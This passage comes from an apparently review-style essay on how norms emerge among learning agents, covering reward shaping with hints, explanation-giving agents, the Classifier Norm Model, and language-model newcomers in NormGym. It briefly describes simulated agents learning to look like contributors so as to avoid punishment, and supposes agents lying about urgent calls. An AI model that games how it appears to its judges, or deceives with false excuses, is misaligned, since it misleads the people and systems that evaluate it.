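After a hint it is −0.27. Both losses are smaller than the 1 point she would lose in quarantine, but they let her learn to avoid the café without being quarantined.

When she goes home, the formula gives her 0 − (−1) = 1 point, which is worth 0.9 when discounted to the previous step. In ordinary shaping, without κ, she would have lost 0.9 on the way to the café, which would cancel this gain. With a tell she lost only 0.45, so the round trip leaves her 0.45 ahead. With a hint she ends up 0.63 ahead. Taken literally, the formula rewards her for breaking the norm, and rewards her more if the warning was vague.

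The same thing happens over a longer run. If Φ₀ is the potential at the start and Φₜ the potential at step t, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

−Φ₀ − (1 − κ) × (γΦ₁ + γ²Φ₂ + γ³Φ₃ + …).

The agent can't change Φ₀, but the second part depends on where the agent goes and disappears only if κ is 1. Shaping is therefore no longer guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Multiplying both terms of the formula by κ would restore the guarantee, because κΦ is itself a potential.

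A second complication is that Φ in this formula depends on the action as well as the state. According to Behboudian and colleagues, an agent with such potentials must add Φ(s, a) back to its learned values when it chooses an action. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) states the same condition. Tzeng and colleagues don't mention this step. New messages also change what the agent expects, but this is not a problem in itself. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes during learning.

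Agents in the hint society did learn to stay at home when ill. Either the other rewards outweighed the bonus for going out, or the program doesn't apply the formula as printed. The list of reward weights suggests the second explanation, since it gives a tell half the weight of a real penalty and a hint 30 per cent.

The difference affects whether hints work as penalties or as information. In its correct form, shaping only informs. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, reports a proof that for a learner that stores a separate value for each state, this kind of shaping is equivalent to using Φ as the learner's initial estimate of each state's value. A hint would then give Becka a first impression of the café, which her own experience could correct. She would find out sooner that quarantine makes going out a bad choice, but if nobody ever quarantined her, she would eventually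 go back. If the program instead deducts 0.3 points for a hint, the hint is a small fine and could deter her without any quarantine.

Behboudian and colleagues showed that an earlier shaping method could change the best policy, although its inventors believed it could not. Nobody had noticed because the original tests used only good advice. Behboudian and colleagues' own method lets advice influence the agent's choices at first, then gradually reduces that influence to zero.

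### Deaths, isolation and vaccination

Tzeng and colleagues trained the agents for 100,000 steps and averaged the results over 20 runs. The simulation lasted 2,000 steps, and every society had stabilized by step 1,500.

| Final result | Primitive | Penalty | Tell | Emote | Hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy agents | 46.3% | 77.6% | 76.3% | 67.1% | 97.5% |
| Dead agents | 41.0% | 19.8% | 20.8% | 29.1% | 2.1% |
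| Vaccinated agents | 82.4% | 36.7% | 35.3% | 32.7% | 93.6% |
| Infected agents who stay at home | 61% | 96% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Number of agents in forced quarantine | – | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Average goal satisfaction | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

The hint society did best on every measure. All four societies with penalties passed the 90 per cent threshold for an isolation norm, but only 1 per cent of infected agents in the hint society were out in public, compared with 4 or 5 per cent in the others. This small difference matters because the disease is so infectious that each infected agent in public can start a new chain of infections.

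The tell society did about as well as the penalty society, although tells had replaced almost half of its quarantines. This fits the experiment in Valencia, where players who could send messages needed far fewer penalties. The Emote society, whose agents expressed emotions, did worse than the penalty society on every measure except forced quarantines. This is surprising, because Tzeng's dissertation, *Understanding the Interplay of Social Signals and Values in Norm Emergence* (2023), had reported that agents with emotions in a simulated grocery shop learned to wait in line with fewer deaths than agents that only sanctioned one another.

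Another odd result is that only 37 per cent of agents got the vaccine with penalties, compared with 82 per cent with no enforcement. Tzeng and colleagues don't explain the drop, but a likely cause is that the norm also bans ill agents from the clinic. The 1-point penalty alone wouldn't keep them away. An agent that wants the vaccine gains 1 point at the clinic and loses 1 at home, so it would do better at the clinic even if quarantine were certain. But quarantine also keeps it from meeting its goals over the next few steps. Healthy agents may stay away too, since they risk quarantine if they look ill.

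The hint society had the same ban, yet 94 per cent of its agents got the vaccine. Perhaps so few were ill that the ban kept almost no one from getting it. We can't tell from the final figures whether vaccination kept infections down or low infections made vaccination possible. Vaccination alone did not prevent heavy losses, since the primitive society vaccinated most of its agents and still lost 41 per cent of them.

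### Did the hints make the difference?

Larger losses from other agents' reactions don't explain the hint society's success, because breaking the norm there loses an agent slightly fewer points on average than in the penalty society. The average loss in the penalty society is 0.38 points, because the chance of a quarantine is 38 per cent. In the tell society it is 0.20 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.29. A hint counts for more than a tell, because it takes 0.5 points immediately and also has a weight of 0.3 as a warning. The average loss in the hint society is therefore 0.20 + 0.18 × 0.8 = 0.34.

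An agent that always feels guilt when it violates the norm and pleasure when it complies is 1 point better off complying, which is as much as it would lose from a quarantine that was sure to happen. The penalty and tell societies have no such emotional incentive. But guilt can't be the whole explanation either, because the Emote society has it too and lost 29 per cent of its agents.

Neither guilt nor warnings improved on penalties when used without the other, but the society with both did far better. Tzeng and colleagues didn't include a society with tells and guilt, which might have done as well as the one with hints, so the experiment can't show that hints are better than tells.

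The hint society's large advantage over the Emote society is also puzzling. According to the published weights, the two differ only in the warning part of the hint, which is worth about 0.05 points per violation (0.18 × 0.3). The disease may have magnified a small difference in behaviour, or the shaping formula may have had unintended effects. Rerunning the hint society with the corrected formula would help distinguish these explanations.

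The evidence on speed is weaker than the article's subtitle, "Faster Emergence, Happier Agents", suggests. Tzeng and colleagues report that the hint and Emote societies passed the 90 per cent threshold sooner than the others, but they show this only in graphs and don't give the number of steps or test the difference. If the graphs cover agents that had already trained for 100,000 steps, they measure how soon ill agents went home in a new outbreak rather than how soon agents learned to go home when ill.

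The agents also may not have learned separately. Tzeng and colleagues use policy parameter sharing, in which agents usually train one common policy. If these agents did, they behaved alike by design from the start, and the simulation tests whether a single policy learns to comply, not whether compliance spreads from one agent to another.

They also set κ by hand, and they report that other values gave similar trends but don't give those results. All communication in the simulation is honest, and agents always recognize hints. Real coldness is more ambiguous. In their example, they point out that David may not have been reacting to Becka at all.

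*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) simplifies the finding, citing it as showing that tells and hints "enforce norms faster than pure sanction". This is roughly what the original authors claim, but readers could easily take it to mean that agents can do without penalties, which the simulation didn't test.

### Explaining the circumstances

Becka's observers speak to her, but in other simulations from the same research group, the agent that broke the norm explains its situation and the others decide whether to sanction it. *Robust Norm Emergence by Revealing and Reasoning about Context* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who takes a call during a meeting. Her colleagues may frown, but if she says that her sick father was calling, they will probably excuse her. They may also learn that the norm against taking calls in meetings has an exception for urgent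 calls.

In the simulation, each agent decides whether to let its owner's phone ring. The owner may be at home, at a party, in a meeting, in a library or in an emergency room, and the caller may be a relative, a friend, a co-worker or a stranger. The starting norms conflict: for instance, one requires phones to stay silent in meetings, and another requires people to answer calls from their families.

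The simulation compares three kinds of agent. "Fixed" agents follow the starting norms and choose at random when these conflict. "Sanctioning" agents learn from the reactions they get but keep judging others by the starting norms. "Poros" agents also learn, and they tell those nearby who is calling and whether the call is urgent. An agent that hears this works out what it would have done in the same situation and objects only if it would have acted differently.

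Ajmeri and colleagues ran this simulation with 250 and with 1,000 agents for 3,000 steps. The figures below are for agents that give equal weight to everyone's payoff. Social experience combines the payoffs of the people affected by a call, and cohesion is the share of those people who think the agent complied with the norms.

| Agents | Social experience | Cohesion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.53 to 0.56 | about 52% |
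| Sanctioning | 1.11 to 1.22 | 61% to 64% |
| Poros | 2.14 to 2.19 | 82% to 83% |

The gains were about the same among selfish agents but much smaller among considerate agents, which care more about their neighbours' payoffs than their own. The considerate agents ignored calls they should have answered, and cohesion was only 48 per cent with explanations and 41 per cent without.

Part of the improvement in social experience comes from how the payoffs are set. Suppose a friend calls someone in a library for a chat. If the phone rings, the caller and the phone's owner gain 0.5 each, and a neighbour who hears no explanation loses 1, for a total of 0. If the phone stays silent, the caller loses 0.5 and the neighbour gains 1, for a total of 0.5. If the phone rings and the neighbour accepts the explanation, the neighbour gains 1 and the total rises to 2. The model therefore gives the neighbour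 the same payoff for a ring with an accepted explanation as for silence. In reality, a good excuse may stop people from being annoyed without making them glad that the phone rang.

The higher cohesion could come from either or both of two differences between Poros agents and sanctioning agents. Poros agents give and hear explanations, and they update the standard by which they judge others. An agent whose standards can change might object less often even without an explanation. The experiment also gives little evidence about speed, since all three kinds of agent behaved alike for about the first 1,000 steps, while they built up a record of past calls.

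### Giving reasons

Poros agents learn what to do in each situation but don't store norms as explicit rules. In *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms*, Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh (2022) designed agents that learn rules of the form "if the call is urgent, ring". An agent starts without rules and generates its own by combining and changing the conditions of successful ones. It learns how much reward to expect from each rule and chooses the action with the highest expected reward, giving more weight to rules whose reward predictions have been accurate.

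An agent explains an action by naming the rules behind it. Suppose Alice's phone rings in a meeting and her agent names two rules: always ring for urgent calls, and always ring for family. Charlie's agent follows only the first, so it ignores the second and weighs the first against its own rule that phones should stay silent in meetings. If it values the rule about urgent calls more, it accepts the explanation. Otherwise it sanctions Alice, and her agent lowers its estimate of the rules it followed. An explanation therefore prevents a sanction only if it names a rule that the other agent already follows and values more than its rule against the action.

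Agrawal and colleagues compared these agents with agents that learn rules in the same way but don't explain them. They ran each simulation eight times, for 10,000 steps each time. Pragmatic agents weigh everyone's payoff equally, considerate agents count only others' payoffs, and selfish agents count only their own. A mixed society has all three. Adoption is the average share of agents that follow a norm, counting only norms that passed the 90 per cent threshold.

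| Society | Cohesion without explanations | Cohesion with explanations | Adoption without explanations | Adoption with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | 55.6% | 88.8% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| Considerate | 69.7% | 77.5% | 93.7% | 97.2% |
| Mixed | 57.5% | 77.7% | 95.1% | 95.8% |
| Selfish | 49.2% | 68.5% | 96.1% | 95.9% |

Explanations greatly increased cohesion, the share of actions that others accepted, but they hardly changed how widely agents followed the norms that had emerged. Among selfish agents, they made no significant difference to adoption. Selfish agents give and judge explanations like the others, but they ignore how anyone responds, so the responses can't change which norms they learn. Cohesion rose among them only because selfish neighbours accept selfish reasons.

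Explanations changed the content of the norms. In the pragmatic society without them, agents learned cautious norms, such as ringing for urgent calls, for people the owner knows, and in emergency rooms. With explanations, the main norm was to ring every time, and 91 per cent of agents followed it. This would include a stranger calling for a chat in a library, where ringing gives everyone involved a combined total of 0 points, even if the neighbour accepts the noise, and silence gives 2. The learning method tends to replace specific rules with general ones, which may be why the exception for such calls disappeared.

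The payoffs also encourage such a norm, because neighbours gain when an agent does what they would have done. Once neighbours expect phones to ring, they lose a point when a phone stays silent in the library. Explanations helped these agents agree, but the higher cohesion isn't evidence that the norm was good.

Giving reasons worked about as well as giving a full account of the circumstances, and revealed about 20 per cent less information. After 3,000 steps, cohesion was 73.8 per cent among agents that gave reasons and 74.3 per cent among Poros agents, which gave the full account.

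Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, looked further into how much an agent needs to reveal. They simulated 200 agents, half valuing health and half freedom, who decided whether to wear masks. In one society, agents shared everything they knew about their situation, and in another they shared the rules behind their decision. In the third, they shared those rules but left out private details unrelated to either side's values. For example, someone with eczema could tell a health-conscious colleague that the office was safe without mentioning her skin.

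Agents in the third society withheld a quarter of their private information, while those in the other two withheld almost none. Other agents still accepted the third society's explanations slightly more often, 60 per cent of the time compared with 58 per cent, so revealing more information did not make explanations more persuasive. The third society's average payoff was also higher, at 0.70 compared with 0.59 and 0.62. All three societies gave explanations, so this experiment can't show whether explaining works better than penalties.

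All of these agents tell the truth, which matters more for excuses than for hints because neighbours can't see whether a call is urgent. An agent that wanted its phone to ring could claim that every call was urgent, and the others would either accept the noise or stop believing excuses, including true ones. Ajmeri and colleagues suggested studying white lies, such as saying that a son is in hospital when he is in drug rehabilitation. Such a lie protects privacy without inventing an excuse, so it would be less damaging than a false claim of urgency.

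In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, researchers from these groups (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) propose treating justified violations as evidence that a norm needs revision, and emotional reactions to enforcement as evidence of how well the norm fits people's values. They also point out that the field has no measure that distinguishes agents that have internalised a norm from agents that only fear the penalty. The 99 per cent isolation rate in the hint society could reflect either internalisation or fear. A final phase without messages or penalties, like the one in Valencia, would show whether agents that had learned from hints stayed at home longer than agents that had learned from quarantine.

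## How can an agent learn a norm by watching others being sanctioned?

When a manager tells someone off for using a phone in a meeting, everyone at the table learns from it. A simple reinforcement learner wouldn't, because its own reward didn't change. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) lists learning norms by observing others among the things standard reinforcement learning models have trouble explaining.

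In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) designed an agent, the Classifier Norm Model, that learns from other agents' punishments. Each agent uses the group's past punishments to predict what the group will punish next, and gets a small internal reward for punishing the same things. Groups of these agents free-rode less and agreed more on what to work on. However, watching teaches an agent only whom to punish, and it learns to comply by being punished itself.

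### A game with public sanctions

In a game with public sanctions, everyone can see who punished whom, and also who could have done so but didn't. Whenever one agent is in a position to punish another, it has a sanctioning opportunity. After each step, every agent receives a list of the latest opportunities in the form

(i, j, c, z).

Here agent i could have punished agent j, c is the context in which i chose, and z is 1 if i punished j and 0 if it didn't. The context can be everything i has seen and done so far, but in these simulations it is only what i could see at that moment.

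Vinitsky and colleagues use car horns as an example. A driver has a sanctioning opportunity whenever another driver is close enough to hear the horn. If Ann honks at a driver who has just cut in front of her, the record contains the situation and a 1, for a sanction. If she drives behind someone who keeps to his lane and she doesn't honk, the record contains that situation and a 0, for no sanction. Dashboard cameras and microphones could send these records to a database that every car can read.

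Agents share only their sanctions, and don't see one another's rewards or the rules by which others choose their actions. For example, a company might not be allowed to publish what its self-driving cars are trained to maximise, and human drivers can't broadcast how satisfied they are from moment to moment, but both the cars and the drivers can sanction others by honking.

The record is crude because it counts every silence as approval and every punishment as disapproval. A driver may keep quiet because she is patient or distracted, and people also honk to warn others of danger. Agents in these simulations sometimes attack a rival to get at its food, which isn't a sanction in the sense used here because the attacker isn't trying to make anyone comply. The method can still work if disapproval leaves a pattern that stands out from the noise.

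### Predicting what the group will punish

Each agent has its own classifier, a neural network that looks at a context c and gives a number Ψ(c) between 0 and 1 for how likely punishment is. Training lowers the average error over the M opportunities in the record:

L = −(1/M) × Σ [ z log Ψ(c) + (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c)) ].

If the classifier predicts punishment with probability 0.8, the error is 0.22 when punishment follows and 1.61 when it doesn't, so confident mistakes count the most.

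Agents let most opportunities pass, and a classifier could get a low error on the full record by predicting approval almost everywhere. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore trained it on samples of 32 punishments and 1,024 non-punishments, and gave both samples the same total weight. This changes the meaning of Ψ. Suppose agents have punished grey agents at 60 of 1,000 opportunities and red agents at 30 of 1,000. Grey agents make up 67 per cent of those punished and 49 per cent of those spared, so with equal weights the best estimate for grey is

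67 / (67 + 49) = 0.58.

The value for red is 0.40. The classifier would label grey as disapproved, although agents leave grey agents unpunished 94 per cent of the time. A value above 0.5 means only that the group punishes that kind of case more often than average.

### A reward for punishing with the group

When an agent punishes another, it gains an extra reward of α if its own classifier's prediction, Ψ, is at least 0.5, and loses β if Ψ is lower. If it doesn't punish, it neither gains nor loses. The agent also receives Ψ as an input when it chooses its action.

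In most of the experiments, β was twice α. Suppose that α is 1 and β is 2, that the classifier disapproves of grey, and that six grey agents and four red ones come within range.

| What the agent does | Extra reward |
|---|---|
| Punishes nobody | 0 |
| Punishes all ten | 6 × 1 − 4 × 2 = −2 |
| Punishes only the grey agents | 6 × 1 = 6 |

Indiscriminate punishment produces a net gain only if the classifier labels more than two-thirds of the agents in range as disapproved. If α and β were equal, the threshold would be half, and punishing all ten agents would produce a net gain of 2.

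The extra reward applies only to punishing, not to obeying the norm, so an agent has to learn from its ordinary reward that disapproved conduct leads to losses. In this model, a punishment lowers the offender's reward and shows other agents which conduct is disapproved.

### Planting berries and cleaning up pollution

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the agents in two simulated worlds. In the berry game, 16 agents walk around a field with 384 sites where red, green or blue berries can grow. They can replant a site in another colour. Half of them earn 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half earn 2 for green and 1 for any other. At each step, an empty site grows a berry with a probability of 0.0000025 times the number of sites of its colour, so berries grow fastest when all the sites have the same colour. Ignoring sites that already hold a ripe berry, and assuming that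 all agents eat the same mix of colours, the formula gives these totals for the group:

| Colours on the 384 sites | Berries per 100 steps | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| A third of each | 12 | 16 |
| All blue | 37 | 37 |
| All red or all green | 37 | 55 |

Everyone gains if the group agrees on a colour, but two problems make agreement hard to reach. The first is the start-up problem, where early work achieves almost nothing unless others join in. When the colours are evenly split, turning one green site red adds only 0.005 berries per 1,000 steps, and another agent may soon turn it back. The second is the free-rider problem. When 300 sites are already red and the rest are evenly split, turning one more red adds 1.3 berries per 1,000 steps, but 16 agents share them, so the planter can expect less than a tenth of a berry and would do better to spend the time eating.

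*Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier version with 24 agents and five colours. Even when all the agents liked the same colour best, they stopped extending it once it covered about 58 per cent of the field. They could use a "zapping" beam to remove one another from the game temporarily, but groups agreed on a colour more thoroughly without it. The ability to punish can therefore do harm if nothing directs it at agents who don't contribute.

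In the cleaning game, agents earn a point for each apple they eat, and two kinds of pollution affect how fast apples grow. No apples grow if agents clean up both kinds equally, so they have to concentrate on one kind, and enough of them have to clean instead of eating. The growth formula in the paper's appendix can't be right as printed, because it gives almost the same number of apples whatever the mix of pollution. It multiplies a term by 0.25 when it should probably divide by 0.25.

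In both games, agents take on the colour of the berry they last planted or the pollution they last cleaned, and they can turn grey when they eat. An observer can therefore recognise a likely free-rider without having watched it. These colours can mislead, because agents can learn to look like contributors and the classifier can check only how they look. In early trials of the berry game, when one colour covered nearly the whole field and there was little left to plant, agents kept recolouring berries just to avoid looking like free-riders. Vinitsky and colleagues responded by making agents less likely to turn grey as the field became more uniform.

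An agent punishes another by zapping it from up to three squares away. The first zap freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it for 50. A target zapped again while marked loses 10 points and leaves the game for 25 steps. Zapping takes a turn, but an agent can gain from it because a frozen rival can't eat the nearest berry.

### Better-aimed punishment

Vinitsky and colleagues compared groups of agents using their Classifier Norm Model with groups of ordinary reinforcement learners, in 20 runs of the berry game and 10 of the cleaning game. In the berry game, the leading colour covered more than half the field on average when agents used the model, and they earned more than the ordinary learners. In the cleaning game, agents using the model concentrated more on one kind of pollution and again earned more. These earnings include losses from zaps but exclude the internal reward for punishing,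 which would inflate them. Results varied widely between runs, and in the berry game one group returned to free-riding late in training.

The agents earned more, but not by punishing less. They zapped each other about as often as ordinary learners did in the berry game, and more often in the cleaning game. In the berry game, free-riders and agents that planted the second most common colour were more likely to be zapped, relative to agents that planted the leading colour, than they were among ordinary learners. These differences give agents a reason to work and to plant the same colour.

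The cleaning game is weaker evidence for this explanation because its agents punished more often as well as differently. A useful control would have rewarded agents for zapping just as often but at random targets. The results of Köster and colleagues suggest that random zapping would have made things worse.

Each agent in these games trained its own network, so agreement had to spread from one agent to another. The result is therefore better evidence of norm emergence than a result from agents that share a single policy, as the agents in the simulated pandemic may have done.

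### How a chance pattern grows

At first the agents behave almost at random, and nobody has told them that free-riding is wrong. By chance, or because they compete for food, they zap some kinds of agent slightly more than others. Since the record is public, every classifier can pick up the same difference. In the earlier example, 60 zaps against 30 in 1,000 were enough to label grey agents as disapproved. Agents now gain by zapping grey agents, so they do it more, the difference in the record widens, and the classifiers' predictions become more certain. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a "bandwagon" effect. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes a similar process for conventions in general, in which a pattern starts to drift in one direction, precedents accumulate, and the drift gains momentum.

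If chance alone decided whom groups punish, they should come to punish planters about as often as free-riders, but the games may make free-riders the more likely target. A grey agent has recently eaten, so it is probably standing near ripe berries, and another agent that wants those berries has a selfish reason to zap it. Early zaps would then hit free-riders disproportionately often, and the classifiers would learn a norm against free-riding from what began as competition for berries. Vinitsky and colleagues don't test this, and they say they can't fully explain how their agents come to select one outcome over another.

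The process does not favour the best colour. Several groups in the berry game ended up with mostly blue berries, which no agent prefers. If agents happen to plant a lot of blue early on and zap free-riders, the classifiers learn to label planting blue as approved, and an agent that switches to red risks punishment.

Under the growth formula, a field of blue berries gives the group more than twice as many points as an even mix, so the blue norm is much better than no norm. But a red field would give half the agents twice as much per berry and the others no less. A norm can therefore solve the start-up and free-rider problems even when a different norm would make some agents better off and none worse off. Vinitsky and colleagues add that there may be games in which their agents would settle only on harmful or very unfair norms. They reasonably regard this as realistic in a model of human societies,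 but anyone using this method to run real vehicles or markets would need a way to correct a bad initial norm.

### Forgetting what was forbidden

Vinitsky and colleagues changed one part of the design at a time in the cleaning game, with ten runs for each change.

| Change | Effect on what the group earned |
|---|---|
| The classifier never stops learning | Rose sharply at first, then fell quickly |
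| Agents learn only from sanctions they see directly | Less than with the full design, more than ordinary learners |
| α and β are both 0.9 | Slightly less than with the full design, more than ordinary learners |

The decline when the classifier keeps learning is the most surprising result, because we would expect more data to help. In the main experiments, Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifier after 100 million steps in the berry game and 50 million in the cleaning game, and they offer two possible reasons why this was necessary.

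One problem is that agents can forget a norm once everyone follows it. When free-riding leads to losses, agents give it up, and the record no longer contains any grey agents, punished or spared. The classifier keeps adjusting its connections to fit the cases that remain. These connections also produce its judgement of grey agents, so that judgement can change without any examples to correct it. Machine learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. If an agent later tries free-riding, the others may no longer recognise it as a violation, and free-riding can spread again.

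The other is that agents go on zapping cooperators occasionally, by accident or over an apple, and the classifier mistakes these zaps for disapproval. The equal weighting of punishments and non-punishments makes this mistake very likely. Suppose everyone now cleans red pollution. Red agents then make up 100 per cent of those zapped and 100 per cent of those spared, and the best estimate for them is

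100 / (100 + 100) = 0.5.

The agents treat an estimate of 0.5 as disapproval. Even if the estimate varies slightly between scenes, the classifier's output will favor punishing cooperators in many of them. On this account, the agents replace the old norm with a wrong one, and a different weighting might prevent this.

Norms in Axelrod's metanorms game were vulnerable for a related reason: agents' vengefulness drifted once nobody defected. The agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* also lost norms collectively as older agents died and newcomers learned by watching the rest. Prohibitions survived, but duties such as cleaning a polluted river disappeared because each applied to only one role, so newcomers rarely saw anyone perform it.

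Stopping the classifier's training protects the norm, but the agent then can't learn the norms of another group, even though Vinitsky and colleagues present adaptation to local driving customs as a benefit of a public record. The designers also have to choose when to stop, and Vinitsky and colleagues did so when the classifier's accuracy passed 90 per cent. If the record is a permanent database, as in the car example, the classifier could instead keep training on old cases, which should reduce forgetting, but they didn't test this.

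The other two changes did less damage. Agents that learned only from sanctions they saw themselves had fewer examples but still did better than ordinary learners, so a public record helps but isn't essential. The test with equal rewards is hard to interpret because it changed two things. It lowered the threshold at which indiscriminate punishment becomes worthwhile, and it reduced the loss for punishing against the prediction from 2 points to 0.9, which is less than an apple is worth. An agent could then gain points overall by zapping an innocent rival to get one more apple. Zapping an innocent rival could also bring a net gain in the main version of the berry game, where that loss was 0.4.

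### A motive that the designers supplied

The strongest reason for caution is that Vinitsky and colleagues give the agents a motive to punish with the group, through α and β, rather than having them learn it. This removes the second-order free-riding that undermined the norm in Axelrod's norms game. An agent still uses up a turn when it zaps, but it gets α in return, which in the cleaning game equals the reward for an apple. The model shows how agents that already want to enforce a common standard can arrive at one, but not why they would want to.

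*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) says that some earlier methods rely on special conditions, such as the assumption that punishing brings its own benefit. It aims to have agents learn a policy for punishing instead. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* objects more broadly that any theory based on rewards has to take them as given, and so struggles to explain where people's preferences come from. It compares reward functions to the epicycles that Ptolemy added to make his astronomy fit the observations.

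The assumption is reasonable for people. Fehr and Gächter's players paid to punish strangers, and by the age of six, children will give up something of their own to punish selfishness among children they don't know. The assumption is also legitimate in engineering, because designers decide what their agents are rewarded for. But a problem arises when there are many designers, as with cars from competing companies, the case Vinitsky and colleagues start from. A company could leave the motive out of its cars, which would then benefit from other cars' enforcement without doing any themselves. Second-order free-riding would then return among the companies. An experiment that mixed agents with and without the motive could show how many such free-riders a norm can survive.

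### Learning from what goes unpunished

The agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, which learn norms without sanctions, look for conduct that self-interest can't explain. Suppose a learner thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that picking apples on someone else's land is forbidden. It then sees a hungry agent walk past such apples. If it expects this 95 per cent of the time under the norm and 30 per cent of the time without it, the probability of the norm rises to

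0.1 × 0.95 / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.26.

After two more such sightings, it is 0.78. In the simulation, a newcomer watched three experienced agents that followed five norms, and it learned most of them within 300 steps. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents in the berry game trained for hundreds of millions of steps. But the newcomer had a large head start, because it began with a working model of its world and a list of 68 possible norms that included the right ones. The berry game agents began with untrained networks and raw images.

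After 300 steps the newcomer had found 83 per cent of the real norms, but only 32 per cent of the norms it believed in were real. For example, newcomers came to think that nobody was allowed to move when the river was more than 55 per cent polluted, because the others cleaned the river regularly and it never got that dirty. An agent that only watches conduct can't tell whether others are avoiding an action or the situation just never comes up. It can learn this from sanctions if someone eventually takes the action and it sees whether the others object.

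Language-model agents have trouble learning norms from seeing others sanctioned. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent in a simulated place, such as a café or a clothing store, with a hidden and arbitrary norm about where to walk, how to queue or which seats to take. A red cross appears on anyone who breaks the norm. The agent has 200 steps to work out the norm, and then has to complete new tasks without breaking it.

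| Newcomer | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% |

The human result somewhat overstates how well people do. It covers half of the 50 norms, and Li and colleagues kept only the best of about four attempts at each. GPT-5.6 Sol did well when it knew the norm, so its main difficulty was discovering the norm.

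The models' beliefs improved most after they had broken the norm themselves, less after they had seen someone else break it, and hardly at all after they had seen others comply. Human players reported relying mainly on watching others, or on both watching others and their own experience. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed it must keep more than six squares away from members of other groups. It saw others break this imaginary rule 173 times without getting a red cross, and gave up the belief only when it got a red cross for its own move.

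The experiment's design may explain part of this. The prompt kept a permanent list of violations but only the last ten steps of everything else, so most of those 173 harmless moves were no longer in it. The Classifier Norm Model also trains on unpunished conduct, because it records a 0 each time an agent passes up a chance to sanction. The ten-step limit can't explain why the models learned less from other agents' violations than from their own, since both stayed on the list. Li and colleagues also trained a small model to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' actions. Its success rate on unfamiliar norms rose from 0 to 13.7 per cent, but it still learned almost nothing from what the others did.

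## Why do groups come to punish the same things, including harmless ones?

In NormGym, the program defines what counts as a violation, and every red cross is based on the same hidden norm. Members of a real group have to agree on what to punish themselves. A woman who scolds a stranger for jumping the queue achieves little if nobody else objects, and the others may tell her to mind her own business, so she would like to know what they would object to before she speaks up.

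### The punishers' coordination problem

Suppose Ruth and Omar live between a man who plays loud music and a woman who leaves rubbish on the stairs. Ruth and Omar each have time to confront one neighbour per evening. Either neighbour will ignore a single complaint but give in to two. The music bothers Ruth more, and the rubbish bothers Omar more.

| What happens | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Both confront the man about the music | 3 | 1 |
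| Both confront the woman about the rubbish | 1 | 3 |
| They confront different people | −1 | −1 |
| Only Ruth confronts someone | −1 | 0 |
| Only Omar confronts someone | 0 | −1 |
| Both stay at home | 0 | 0 |

If Ruth goes to the man's door, she gains 3 if Omar comes too and loses 1 if he doesn't. Going is better than staying at home only if she thinks he is more than 25% likely to come. Omar gains just 1 from quieter evenings, so he would have to think Ruth is more than 50% likely to come.

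If Omar is going to the man's door, Ruth does best by joining him, so this isn't second-order free-riding. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) describes punishment by third parties as turning a problem of cooperation into one of coordination. People who are willing to punish still have to settle on the same target.

If Ruth and Omar can't communicate, they may end up guessing. In one equilibrium, Ruth goes to the man two evenings in three and to the woman otherwise, and Omar does the reverse. They meet at the same door on only four evenings in nine, and each averages a third of a point.

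The game theorist Robert Aumann's idea of a correlated equilibrium describes how they could do better. Suppose something outside the game, such as a coin toss or an official, recommends an action to each player. The recommendations form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by ignoring them as long as the others follow theirs. For every player i, every recommended action a and every alternative b,

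E[ uᵢ(a, others) | a ] ≥ E[ uᵢ(b, others) | a ].

Each side is player i's average payoff, given what the recommendation a reveals about what the others will do.

Suppose the caretaker of the building tosses a coin each morning and posts a notice naming either the music or the rubbish. On a music day, Ruth expects Omar at the man's door. She gets 3 by going there, −1 by going to the woman and 0 by staying at home. Omar, who expects Ruth at the man's door, gets 1, −1 and 0 for the same choices. On rubbish days their positions are reversed, so neither gains by ignoring the notice, and each averages 2 points instead of a third of a point. The caretaker has only let Ruth and Omar know what to expect of each other, without threatening anyone or changing any payoff.

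The caretaker could also name the music every day. Omar would still do best to follow, although he would get 1 point and Ruth would get 3. A group can therefore agree firmly on what to punish even if the choice is unfair.

### A shared source

In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2012) build a theory of law on this kind of coordination. They show that even without police, collective punishment by ordinary members can deter wrongdoing. Law contributes a public classification of acts as wrongful or not, so that people punish the same ones. Sarkar and colleagues call the source of such a classification a classification institution. It can be a chief, a group of elders or a court.

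According to *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), medieval Iceland came close to the model. A "law speaker" could publicly label an act unlawful, and juries of citizens declared offenders outlaws. Citizens, rather than a public force, carried out the sentence. They had to shun outlaws and could take an outlaw's property or even his life without repercussions.

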